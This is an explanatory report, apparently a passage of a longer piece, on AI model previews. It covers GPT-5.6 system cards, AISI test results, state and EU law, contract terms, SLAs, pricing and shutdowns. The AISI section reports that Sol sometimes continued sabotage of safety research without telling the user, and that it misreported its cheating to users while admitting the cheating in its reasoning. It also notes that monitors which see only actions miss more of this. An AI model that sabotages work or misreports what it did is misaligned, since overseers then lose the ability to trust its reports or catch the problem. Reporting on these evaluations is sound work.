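| Dangerous capabilities | Results from SecureBio, Irregular and METR | Adds AISI's cyber tests |
| Undermining safeguards | No section | AISI's tests for sabotage and hidden misbehaviour |
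| Sandbagging | Results from Apollo Research | Same |
| Safeguards | Sufficient for the preview, in OpenAI's judgement | Sufficient for general release; adds outside red teaming and new monitoring scores |
| Trusted access | Plans for reserving sensitive capabilities | Adds account-security rules and limits on high-risk users and places |
| What partners found | Nothing | Nothing |

The unchanged parts include known weaknesses. In both cards, OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 models did worse than earlier ones on difficult prompts involving gore. OpenAI's launch-day PDF gives scores of 70.8% for Sol, 60.0% for Terra and 58.5% for Luna, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI points to extra protections for ChatGPT users it believes are under 18, but these don't apply to products that other companies build on the API.

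#### What AISI's results added

The largest additions came from AISI. Sol completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Sol never finished a second simulation with more security measures, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. Real networks are larger and more complicated than the simulated ones.

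Results are also hard to follow from one card to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had reported one success in ten on the 32-step attack, whereas the comparison gives two. AISI may have repeated the test, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

AISI also tested whether Sol would sabotage research on AI safety. It found no confirmed cases when Sol started a task from the beginning. In another test, AISI placed Sol in the middle of a task that already contained sabotage, and Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, Sol discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it to the user. The 76% figure is probably based on few cases, since Sol rarely continued the sabotage.

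A finding about monitoring was more useful for partners. Monitoring systems with access only to Sol's actions were much less reliable at catching hidden misbehaviour than systems that also had access to its reasoning. When AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossible targets, the model often played down its cheating in messages to the user while calling it cheating in its reasoning. A company testing Sol on its own code would have wanted to know this in June. OpenAI may have told partners privately, but it did not publish the finding until the preview was over.

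#### A change of wording

In the June card, OpenAI wrote that models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at "exploiting those vulnerabilities in real attacks". In the safeguards section of the July card, it instead compared finding and fixing them with "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

The July version is much less reassuring, because a model that fails against a hardened target could still be good at exploiting vulnerabilities in a small company's network, which is roughly what AISI found. But OpenAI left the earlier wording in the July card's introduction, so the document now contains both claims, and people who read only the summary will see the more reassuring one.

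#### The missing partners

In June OpenAI said it would coordinate closely with partners during the preview. The July card doesn't specify how many partners there were, what work they did, how many problems they reported or which changes resulted. OpenAI had tightened the cyber safeguards by launch, but readers can't tell whether any partner had asked for that or complained about it.

Some of this can reasonably be left out, because partners' reports may contain confidential code and many complaints about a product have little to do with safety. But OpenAI had said it wanted to learn how often its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, and it could have published the number of wrongly blocked requests without naming a company. A short table of the problems reported, fixed and left open would also have helped show whether the preview was a useful safety test or mainly a delay.

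### Tracking later changes

The online version of the July card has a heading for a change log, but the PDF from launch day has no such section. Anyone using the PDF to find out what changed during the preview has to compare the two cards.

Dated notes in the online text record two other changes. On 27 June OpenAI corrected some charts about metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. On 3 August, almost four weeks after launch, it added tests using GPT-Red, a model trained to invent attacks on other models and particularly good at attacks that hide instructions in outside text. Customers who read the card only on launch day would not have seen these tests.

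A model's name may not identify its version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate card dated 6 August, covers new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions, so two people using "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the same day could have been using different models.

In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the August Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the ChatGPT model it replaced. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but said it had seen no increase in bad replies during online experiments. Those experiments presumably gave ordinary users the new version before its card came out.

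OpenAI now often documents updates separately. Its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, among others. This makes it easier for customers to match each card to its update, provided they can also see the exact version they are using.

Outsiders can help by recording edits themselves. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, logged an edit to the GPT-5.5 card on 11 August that only replaced a link to related reading. The last substantive update was on 24 April, the day after the model's release. Without such a record, a researcher who noticed that the page had changed might search it needlessly for a new safety result.

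### Mythos Preview had a card without a general release

Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, even though it did not plan to make the model generally available. This was the right choice, because the organisations most exposed to a model's hacking capabilities, such as hospitals, need time to prepare for attacks but may never be offered access to the model.

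Outsiders could also use the card to question Anthropic's tests and its reasons for restricting the model while the company was still choosing partners, although they couldn't repeat the tests. In June, thezvi compared the two companies' practices and wrote that OpenAI's cards lacked many things that Anthropic's contained.

A card published on the first day of a preview can't cover everything that matters to the public. Glasswing's partners found most of the vulnerabilities after the card came out, and Anthropic reported the total separately in June. Developers therefore need to publish a later report on what the preview achieved, even when no general release follows.

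### Gemini 2.5 Pro had users before it had a card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025, without a model card, and within days made it available to all users of the free Gemini app. It published a short model card on 16 April and a more detailed report on its safety tests on 28 April. The model became generally available on 17 June.

Tulsee Doshi, a product leader for Gemini, defended the delay in publishing a model card in an interview with TechCrunch on 3 April. Doshi said that Google used experimental releases to collect feedback before a full launch, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google ultimately published the card two months before general availability.

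This defence is weak because "experimental" described Google's plans for the model, not how many people were using it. A free user asking for medical advice faced the same risks in April as in July. Feedback may improve the next version, but that is no reason to delay publishing the results of tests already done.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. The signatories accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it and other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They said the release "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports.

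Google DeepMind told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and other outside groups had tested the model. It also said that AISI had received the model only after the public release. AISI's testing therefore could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

Whether Google broke its promise is less clear than the parliamentarians' letter suggests. The Seoul commitments call on companies to be publicly transparent and to explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment, but they set no deadline for a model card. The parliamentarians' argument is stronger on the purpose of the promise, because people need safety information when they start using a model, whatever the developer calls the release.

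Google has since changed its practice. It published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the day it released the model, even though it also called that release a preview. It restricted the Gemini 4 Carbon preview to selected cyber defenders for 13 days. Late documentation would do less harm in a preview like Carbon's than it did in 2025, because the users are few, have security staff and can ask Google questions directly.

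### The wider record on transparency

Model cards leave out much besides partners' findings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores developers' transparency on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

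The researchers changed the indicators and added companies between the two editions, so greater secrecy by individual developers does not explain the whole fall, but the low average is still informative. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

The GPT-5.6 cards have the same gaps. In June and July, OpenAI described the training data in the same general paragraph, which mentions public information, third-party material, and data from users and human trainers. However, the index doesn't measure when each group of readers gets its information, so a developer could improve its score by publishing an excellent report after its preview has ended.

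### Does the law reach a preview?

Legislators have started to require some of this documentation, but the requirements mostly apply when a system is released, and a preview may or may not count as a release.

#### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

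The law defines "deploy" as "to make a frontier model available to a third party" for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It makes no exception for free access or for a small number of users, so giving a model to one company can count as deployment.

An exception covers giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It clearly applies to METR or AISI but does not fit Glasswing well. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview mainly so that they could repair their software, though their feedback was also useful.

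GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. OpenAI wanted to learn how its safeguards affected partners' work, which suggests evaluation, but it also published ordinary prices, which suggests use. The law has no rule for weighing a mixed purpose, or for deciding whether the developer's purpose counts for more than the partner's. OpenAI avoided the problem by publishing a card on the first day.

A less open developer could call its whole preview an evaluation and publish nothing until general release. That claim would be plausible if the contract limited partners to tests and banned live use. If partners then used the model mainly for paid work, calling the preview an evaluation shouldn't protect the developer. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

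Some duties in SB 53 apply whether or not a model has been deployed. Large developers must periodically send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, even if the model involved has never left the company. Before a preview begins, officials may therefore know about a danger that partners and the public don't know about.

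#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of the 2026 previews. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The version legislators passed in June already excluded access for developing or evaluating a model from its definition of deployment. A dispute about a preview in New York is therefore also likely to depend on the preview's purpose.

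The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. If a preview lasts less than two weeks, a report with a 15-day deadline would not be due until after the preview had ended.

#### The EU's AI Act

In the EU, most duties for a general-purpose model begin when its developer places it on the market. The AI Act defines this as first supplying the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Providing access through an API counts as supplying the model, so a free preview for one European company could trigger these duties.

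Developers must then have technical documentation ready for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risks, its developer must also do further safety testing, keep the model secure and report incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also agree to give the European Commission a safety report by the time the model reaches the market, though the report may be slightly delayed. Much of this information goes to officials and customers, so a developer could comply with the act without publishing anything like a system card.

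The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that its preview is a test. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and it can't apply once the developer has supplied the model for commercial use. A partner could reasonably claim to be testing if it runs benchmarks on copies of old code, but that claim would be very weak if it uses the model to write software for its customers.

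The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The GPT-5.6 preview ended 24 days before that date, and the Carbon preview took place after it. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

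### A free preview for 20 companies

Suppose a large developer gives 20 companies a free preview of a new frontier model on 1 February 2027 and releases it to everyone else on 14 February. One of the 20 is a German engineering company, and the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under EU law.

If the partners mainly use the model for their own work, the developer should treat 1 February as the release date everywhere. Neither the lack of payment nor the small number of partners makes a difference under SB 53 or the AI Act. The developer needs to have its public report for California and its documentation for the EU ready before any partner logs in.

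If the partners mainly evaluate the model on test data and keep it out of live services, the developer can make a good case for waiting.

| Law | Due date if partners mainly do their own work | Due date if partners mainly evaluate the model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 February | 14 February |
| RAISE Act | Probably 1 February | Probably 14 February |
| AI Act | 1 February | 14 February, if the testing exemption applies |

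Leaving out the German company would postpone most of the EU duties until 14 February, even if the other 19 partners used the model for ordinary work. The developer would still have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk. Developers usually learn this well before a preview. The possible delay to the other duties still gives developers a reason to leave European companies out of previews, which would add to the complaints that European banks made about Mythos.

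Suppose that on 5 February the developer discovers that the model has deceived its monitoring system in a way that seriously raises the risk of a catastrophe. If this counts as a critical safety incident under both state laws, the developer must report it to New York by 8 February. California's ordinary deadline is 20 February, six days after the model goes on general sale. California would require a report within 24 hours if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise, the developer could launch the model before reporting the incident to California. The developer might not tell the 20 partners unless their contracts required it.

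## From preview to paid tiers with guarantees

OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on 9 July 2026 at the prices it had set for the preview. The main change for the 20 or so partners was legal. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anything the company offers as an alpha, preview, early access or beta comes "as-is". OpenAI does not promise that such a service will keep running, that customers' data will be secure or that the service will ever become generally available. It also refuses to indemnify preview users, so it won't cover their costs if they are sued over the model's output. A preview partner can therefore pay the full price without the protection that customers get after general release.

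### What "preview" means in a contract

Microsoft's preview terms have similar exclusions. Azure customers may use early access previews only for internal testing, which they must keep confidential. Microsoft normally promises to defend customers against copyright claims over what its AI services produce, but this Customer Copyright Commitment does not cover early access previews. A standard Microsoft cloud agreement also excludes previews from the service-level agreement and all limited warranties.

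Under Microsoft's *Preview supplemental terms* for its identity service, Azure AD, customers get no formal support during a private preview. During a public preview they can ask support staff for help, but the normal service-level agreement doesn't apply. Full support begins at general availability. The lack of formal support may matter little in a small partner preview, because partners usually have a contact at the developer, but that person may be harder to reach once the developer has thousands of other customers.

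A company could run a live service on some Google previews but would break its contract by doing so on others. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally restrict previews to testing and forbid customers to show the outputs to a third party. But Google exempts a list of products on its agent platform, including Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and paid previews in general.

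Anthropic labels unfinished features of Claude as either research previews, which are likely to change significantly, or betas, which are stable enough for regular use. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* says that "Not every feature graduates". One whole model, Mythos Preview, did not graduate either.

| Company | Typical preview terms | Terms after general availability |
|---|---|---|
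| OpenAI | No warranty or indemnity; notice of withdrawal can be as short as two weeks | Indemnity for API outputs, with exceptions; normally six months' notice; uptime SLA on some tiers |
| Microsoft Azure | Early access: internal tests only, no copyright protection, no normal SLA | Copyright protection, full support and a 99.9% uptime SLA for OpenAI models |
| Google Cloud | Testing only, with private outputs, unless Google makes an exception | These restrictions end |
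| Amazon Bedrock | Mythos Preview: approved accounts in one region | 99.9% uptime SLA for each region |
| Anthropic | Features may be unreliable, change or disappear | Prepaid use; custom rate limits, invoicing and hands-on support by arrangement |

Paid tiers also come with firmer promises about data. An older version of OpenAI's *Business terms* commits the company not to use business customers' content to improve its services, and to delete that content within 30 days of the contract ending unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it. For previews, OpenAI explicitly declines to promise that content will not be lost or damaged.

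### Who pays if an output infringes copyright

Suppose a company publishes a brochure written by a generally available OpenAI model, and a photographer's agency sues because part of the text copies its catalogue. OpenAI's indemnity for API customers covers claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. The older business terms describe such an indemnity as a duty to defend the customer and pay any damages or settlement.

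The exceptions are wide, though. OpenAI won't pay if the customer should have known the output was likely to infringe, switched off a relevant filter or had no right to use the material in its prompt. It also excludes outputs the customer modified or combined with products from elsewhere. Most companies edit drafts before printing them, and hardly any software consists only of code from one model. Read literally, this exclusion would remove the protection from much ordinary use, including the brochure if somebody in marketing rewrote a paragraph.

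Preview users do not get this limited protection, and they probably do not gain it retroactively when the model becomes generally available. A partner that wrote code with GPT-5.6 on 1 July and shipped it in August would have trouble arguing that OpenAI's indemnity covers the code, because it came from a preview. Partners therefore have a reason to record which work predates the launch, and perhaps to redo the most important parts.

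The older business terms cap liability for most other claims. Neither side owes more in total than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Under this cap, a customer that spends $50,000 a month could recover up to $600,000, and a company that had used only a free OpenAI preview could recover nothing.

### Which tiers carry a guarantee

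Once a system is generally available, customers can buy different levels of service. Most start by paying per token, with no commitment. Developers also sell slower service for work that can wait, at a discount, and faster service at a premium. Large customers can reserve capacity or sign an enterprise agreement that commits them to spending a certain amount each year.

Amazon's uptime SLA applies to Bedrock as a whole, so customers who pay per token are covered too. OpenAI offers its published guarantees on more expensive tiers. A diagram in OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* shows ordinary pay-as-you-go service with 99.5% uptime, but OpenAI doesn't present that figure as an SLA.

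| Tier | How customers pay | Uptime | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Standard | Per token | 99.5% in a diagram | No published SLA |
| OpenAI Fast mode | Per token, at a premium | 99.9% SLA | SLA for GPT-5.6 and older models |
| OpenAI Scale Tier | Reserved capacity, for at least 30 days | 99.9% SLA | SLA |
| Bedrock, pay per token | Per token | 99.9% SLA | None in the SLA |
| Bedrock Reserved | Fixed monthly price, for one or three months | 99.5% target | None in the SLA |
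| Azure OpenAI, reserved | Reserved capacity | 99.9% SLA | SLA |

Bedrock's reserved tier looks odd beside the others because its uptime target is low. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) gives the target as 99.5%, while Amazon pays compensation under its general SLA when uptime falls below 99.9%. Reserved customers mainly get a dependable amount of capacity, and any traffic beyond it goes automatically to the pay-per-token service.

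#### Paying for speed

OpenAI's Fast mode, called Priority processing until July, runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast as normal for twice the price. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a speed SLA for Sol, under which the median request should be faster than 80 tokens per second in 99% of five-minute periods. The remaining 1% adds up to 7 hours and 12 minutes in a 30-day month. Even in a period that meets the target, almost half of the requests can be slower than 80 tokens per second.

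Customers have found the promise hard to check. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, one user pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether the five-minute periods are fixed or sliding. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, "eligible Enterprise agreements may provide service credits" when the service misses its speed target. A small company that pays double for Fast mode without such an agreement may therefore get no compensation when the target is missed.

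None of the GPT-6 models has a speed SLA in Fast mode. A customer that moves from GPT-5.6 to the newest model therefore gives up a guarantee, much as a preview user does, even though the newer model is on general sale. Some data options also lag behind. Fast mode can keep data in the EU for GPT-6.1 Sol but not for GPT-6 Astra, so a European hospital that is legally required to keep its data there might be unable to use Astra in this mode.

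Rate limits also restrict how customers can use a fast, reliable service. Fast mode has the same limits as the standard service, and customers who increase their traffic too quickly drop back to standard speed at the standard price. OpenAI advises customers using more than a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from one million to five million would take four steps, or an hour. A company that wants to move all its users to a new model on launch day has to plan for this.

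#### Reserving capacity

Scale Tier adds the reserved tokens to the customer's rate limit, but customers pay for them whether they use them or not. For GPT-5.5, one unit costs $750 a day and provides 50,000 tokens per minute. With the 30-day minimum, a unit costs at least $22,500.

A customer that used all its reserved capacity around the clock would process 72 million input tokens a day, which would cost $900 in Fast mode at $12.50 per million. Leaving aside discounts for cached text, reserving is therefore cheaper only for a customer that uses more than 750/900, or 83%, of its capacity. Few companies whose traffic falls at night and on weekends will use that much. Scale Tier suits a large, steady service that can't risk hitting its rate limit.

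Anthropic handles much of this privately. Most organisations that use Claude's API prepay for credits, while some receive monthly invoices, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*. Customers who need custom rate limits or hands-on support must contact the company, as Anthropic's *I have created an account in Console* explains. These customers may get good terms, but they can't compare them with a competitor's.

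### Outages in minutes and dollars

In a 30-day month, a service with 99.9% uptime can be down for 43.2 minutes, while one with 99.5% uptime can be down for 216 minutes, or just over three and a half hours. Customers can easily overlook this difference on a price list, though it could mean an outage that lasts all morning.

Providers compensate customers with service credits, which are discounts on later bills. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) gives a credit of 10% of the month's charges if uptime falls below 99.9%, 25% below 99% and 100% below 95%. According to *Azure OpenAI SLA and Support*, a page by the consultancy Redress Compliance, Azure's scale for OpenAI models has the same 10% and 25% steps but no higher one. A customer with a monthly bill of $50,000 would receive the following credits.

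| Total outage in a 30-day month | Credit from Bedrock | Credit from Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 43.2 minutes | None | None |
| Over 43.2 minutes, up to 7 hours 12 minutes | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Over 7 hours 12 minutes, up to 36 hours | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Over 36 hours | $50,000 | $12,500 |

If Bedrock fails completely for five hours, or 300 of the month's 43,200 minutes, uptime falls to 99.31% and the customer receives a $5,000 credit. Five hours of service at this customer's average rate cost about $350, so the credit is much larger than the fee for the lost time. It may still be far less than the customer's losses, for instance if an online shop could not answer questions on its busiest day. Amazon makes the credit the customer's only remedy unless their agreement provides otherwise.

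The figures in the table apply only if the whole bill comes from the region that failed. Amazon calculates credits region by region, so if the customer had spent only $20,000 there, it would receive a $2,000 credit for the same outage.

#### What Amazon counts as an outage

Amazon calculates uptime by dividing the month into five-minute intervals, working out the share of a customer's requests that succeeded in each, and averaging the results. If a service fails one request in 200 throughout the month, its uptime is 99.5% and Amazon owes the customer a 10% credit, even though the service never went down.

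An interval in which the customer sent no requests counts as 100% available. If a 12-hour outage begins at midnight, the service is down for 1.67% of the month, enough for a 25% credit. But a company whose staff start work at 8 a.m. may send requests during only the last four hours of the outage, or 0.56% of the month, so its measured uptime is 99.44% and it gets a 10% credit. A five-minute outage at the busiest time of the month also counts no more than a five-minute outage in which the company sent a single request.

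Only requests that return a 500 code, which signals a server fault, count as errors. Systems normally return a different code when a customer exceeds its rate limit, so rate limits could make the service unusable for an hour without lowering its measured uptime. Amazon also excludes outages caused by factors outside its reasonable control, by faults in the customer's own setup, or by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". The last exclusion is surprising for a service that sells access to models, and it would matter most just after a launch, when nobody has run the model at full scale for long.

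Customers have to claim their credits, and in practice they can't do so without detailed logs. Amazon asks them to open a support case by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, with "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line, the uptime for every affected interval and logs of the failed requests. For Azure, Redress Compliance warns that a claim will probably fail unless the customer opened a support case during the outage.

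#### Two services that depend on each other

Few products rely on a model alone. Suppose a hotel's chatbot needs a model with 99.9% uptime and a booking system with 99.5%. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are working is

0.999 × 0.995 = 0.994,

so the chatbot can be down for about 259 minutes a month. Each supplier could meet its promise exactly and owe the hotel nothing, while guests went without the chatbot for more than four hours. If both outages happened at the same time, the total would be only 216 minutes, but the hotel can't arrange that.

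By the same arithmetic, a backup model could greatly reduce downtime. If two models each had 99.9% uptime, failed independently and could be switched instantly, the hotel would be without a working model for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or less than three seconds a month. In practice, two models in the same cloud region can fail together. The backup will also behave differently from the main model, so the hotel has to test it on its own work beforehand. A partner that keeps its old model running during a preview has already started to set up such a backup.

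### What no tier guarantees

SLAs cover availability and sometimes speed, because both sides can measure them, so a model can have 100% uptime and still give wrong answers. OpenAI's older business terms do not guarantee accurate outputs, and they make customers solely responsible for checking them. They do guarantee that the service will match its documentation "in all material respects". A customer might argue that a system card is documentation, but a card mostly reports test results, and OpenAI could reply that it never promised to repeat them.

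The guarantees don't cover safety either. Microsoft warns that models in preview may be easier to jailbreak and more likely to produce harmful content, and expects customers to add their own protections. After general availability, neither Amazon's credits nor OpenAI's uptime and speed guarantees depend on how many harmful answers the filters miss. If GPT-5.6's monitoring system had missed twice as many attacks a week after launch, customers would have had no claim under these guarantees. A security firm would also have no claim if the filters blocked its legitimate requests all day.

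Customers who build on a model may value unchanged behaviour more than an extra half-hour of uptime. OpenAI's Scale Tier comes closest to guaranteeing this, because customers buy access to a specific saved version of a model, called a snapshot. But filters are separate from the snapshot, so OpenAI could change them without altering the model.

A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement lets customers end the contract if an update materially reduces what the service can do. After OpenAI notifies a customer of such an update, the customer has five business days to decide whether to give 30 days' written notice. This right doesn't cover beta features. Most customers would prefer to keep the old version, which the clause doesn't offer, and five days is little time for a company to rerun its benchmarks and consider alternatives.

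Developers could reasonably promise more than they do. Accuracy is hard to guarantee because it depends on what each customer asks. But developers control their own filters, so they could promise notice before making them stricter, or credits if the filters block more than an agreed share of a customer's approved requests. An honestly run preview would provide the data needed to set that share.

### What happens to the price

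Early users of GPT-3 and Claude had free access at first, then paid for what they used. By July 2023, OpenAI's prices ranged from $0.40 per million tokens for ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, to $20 for davinci, the largest, according to its *Deprecations*.

Anthropic moved the testers in Claude's API private beta to prepaid credits on 16 May 2024. They kept the same models and API keys, so their software didn't need to change. According to Anthropic's *Transitioning from the API private beta to general availability*, they had to add money to their accounts to continue, though researchers working on AI alignment could look into a separate route. This was a smooth end to a preview, but a tester that never set up billing would have lost access.

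A preview's price is a poor guide to the long-term price, as GPT-5.6 shows. OpenAI kept the preview prices at launch, but three weeks later it cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), dated 30 July. Sol became cheaper on 21 August, with a promotional price that would last until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). A forum post, *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), lists the old and new prices.

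Google, by contrast, raised the price of Gemini 4 Carbon after launch. When it opened the model to paying customers on 10 November, Keverenge reported that the introductory prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens would double on 1 December. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they did. The increase also applied to discounted and priority service.

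The effect is clearest in the bill of a customer that uses a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month.

| Model | Monthly cost at general release | Monthly cost after the change | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1,600 | $320 | 30 July |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $4,000 | $3,200 | 30 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $8,000 | $6,000 | 21 August |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $3,000 | $6,000 | 1 December |

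At the new prices, Carbon and Sol cost the same. A company that compared them in November at Google's introductory rate would have found Carbon half the price of Sol, and could easily have made the wrong choice if it overlooked the planned increase. Token prices also don't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Keverenge noted that Carbon uses more tokens than Google's Argon model, so the same job can cost more on Carbon even though Google charges the same rate per token for both.

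OpenAI attributed its cuts to efficiency. It reported that Sol had helped rewrite some of the low-level software that runs the model, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%, and had raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. These gains are far too small on their own to explain an 80% cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to competition, including cheaper Chinese models with open weights, and to customers' growing interest in price. Competition probably explains more of Luna's cut than efficiency does, because Luna is the model that customers could most easily replace with a cheap rival.

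Customers have little contractual protection against price increases. Under OpenAI's older business terms, most increases take effect 14 days after OpenAI posts them, unless an order form sets other terms. Google gave customers three weeks' notice of an increase, which is enough time to adjust a budget but not to rebuild a product around a different model.

### When a preview disappears

A preview can also end without becoming a product. OpenAI's 2021 Codex models, which are unrelated to the later coding tool of the same name, were versions of GPT-3 with extra training on code. Developers had used them for free in a beta for more than a year when OpenAI announced on 20 March 2023 that it would shut them down three days later.

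Developers had used Codex for many purposes besides programming and had three days to replace it. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called this "a major strategic misstep" because it shook confidence in OpenAI just as competition was growing. Codex was free, which explains why OpenAI wanted to stop paying for it but not why it couldn't wait a few weeks.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from the API more gently two years later. It announced on 14 April 2025 that it would remove the preview on 14 July, and recommended GPT-4.1 instead. In a thread about the removal on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that GPT-4.1 came nowhere near GPT-4.5 on their own benchmarks, though another admitted that GPT-4.5 was very expensive. In June, with less than a month to go, VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reported that developers were still objecting.

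OpenAI gave three months' notice before it withdrew the GPT-4.5 preview, but the notice did not reach everybody. A forum user called Karen_McNeil had spent more than a hundred dollars on the model when her code returned an error that it did not exist. She tried a new API key before another user explained that OpenAI had withdrawn the preview. She hadn't realised because the model was still on OpenAI's price list.

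#### How much notice customers get

OpenAI now sets minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. It warns that notice for previews may be much shorter, such as two weeks, and advises customers not to run critical business services on them unless they can switch quickly. Safety or compliance problems can shorten any of these periods.

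| Model | Status | Notice given | Shutdown | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Free beta | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023 | 3 |
| GPT-4.5 | Preview | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | Generally available | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Generally available | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Preview | 5 November 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 88 |

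OpenAI is giving GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 about half the six months' notice its policy promises for generally available models, and it cites no safety or compliance reason. The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview is getting almost as much notice as they are. The six-month policy is still valuable, but customers with slow approval processes cannot rely on it as a guarantee. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date.

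When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires every version that customers have fine-tuned from it. A company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on a new model, if OpenAI still offers fine-tuning. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you", which depends on what OpenAI has approved the customer to use.

A provider can withdraw a paid tier sooner than the model it runs on. In May 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform* release notes that it would remove fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 after about 30 days. Customers who wanted to keep the speed had to move to a newer model.

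#### What researchers lose

A better replacement usually solves the problem for a business, but changing the model changes a researcher's experiment. If a paper reports that Codex solved 40% of some set of problems, another team cannot check that figure on the model OpenAI recommends instead. Three months is often less time than a journal takes to review a paper, so if a reviewer asks for one more test of a preview model, running it may be impossible.

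Some users apparently kept access to Codex for nine months after others lost it in March 2023. OpenAI's records list one Codex model, code-davinci-002, a second time, with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024. The extra time would have let those users finish work in progress, but it doesn't let anyone repeat that work today.

Anyone can still repeat the 2019 experiments on GPT-2 because OpenAI published its weights. If a model is available only through an API, its developer can shut it down because it is dangerous or merely because it is unprofitable, and researchers can then no longer repeat their experiments. They can reduce the damage by saving every output with the exact version and settings, but they can't test new prompts after the shutdown.

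Developers could keep a withdrawn preview running at low capacity for approved researchers, which would cost far less than serving it to everyone. Currently, they tend to offer researchers new models instead. Google, for example, invited scientists to apply for six months of free access to Carbon and Argon through its coding platform, according to EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026). Six months is long enough to run a study, but a team could repeat it two years later only if Google had kept the same version.
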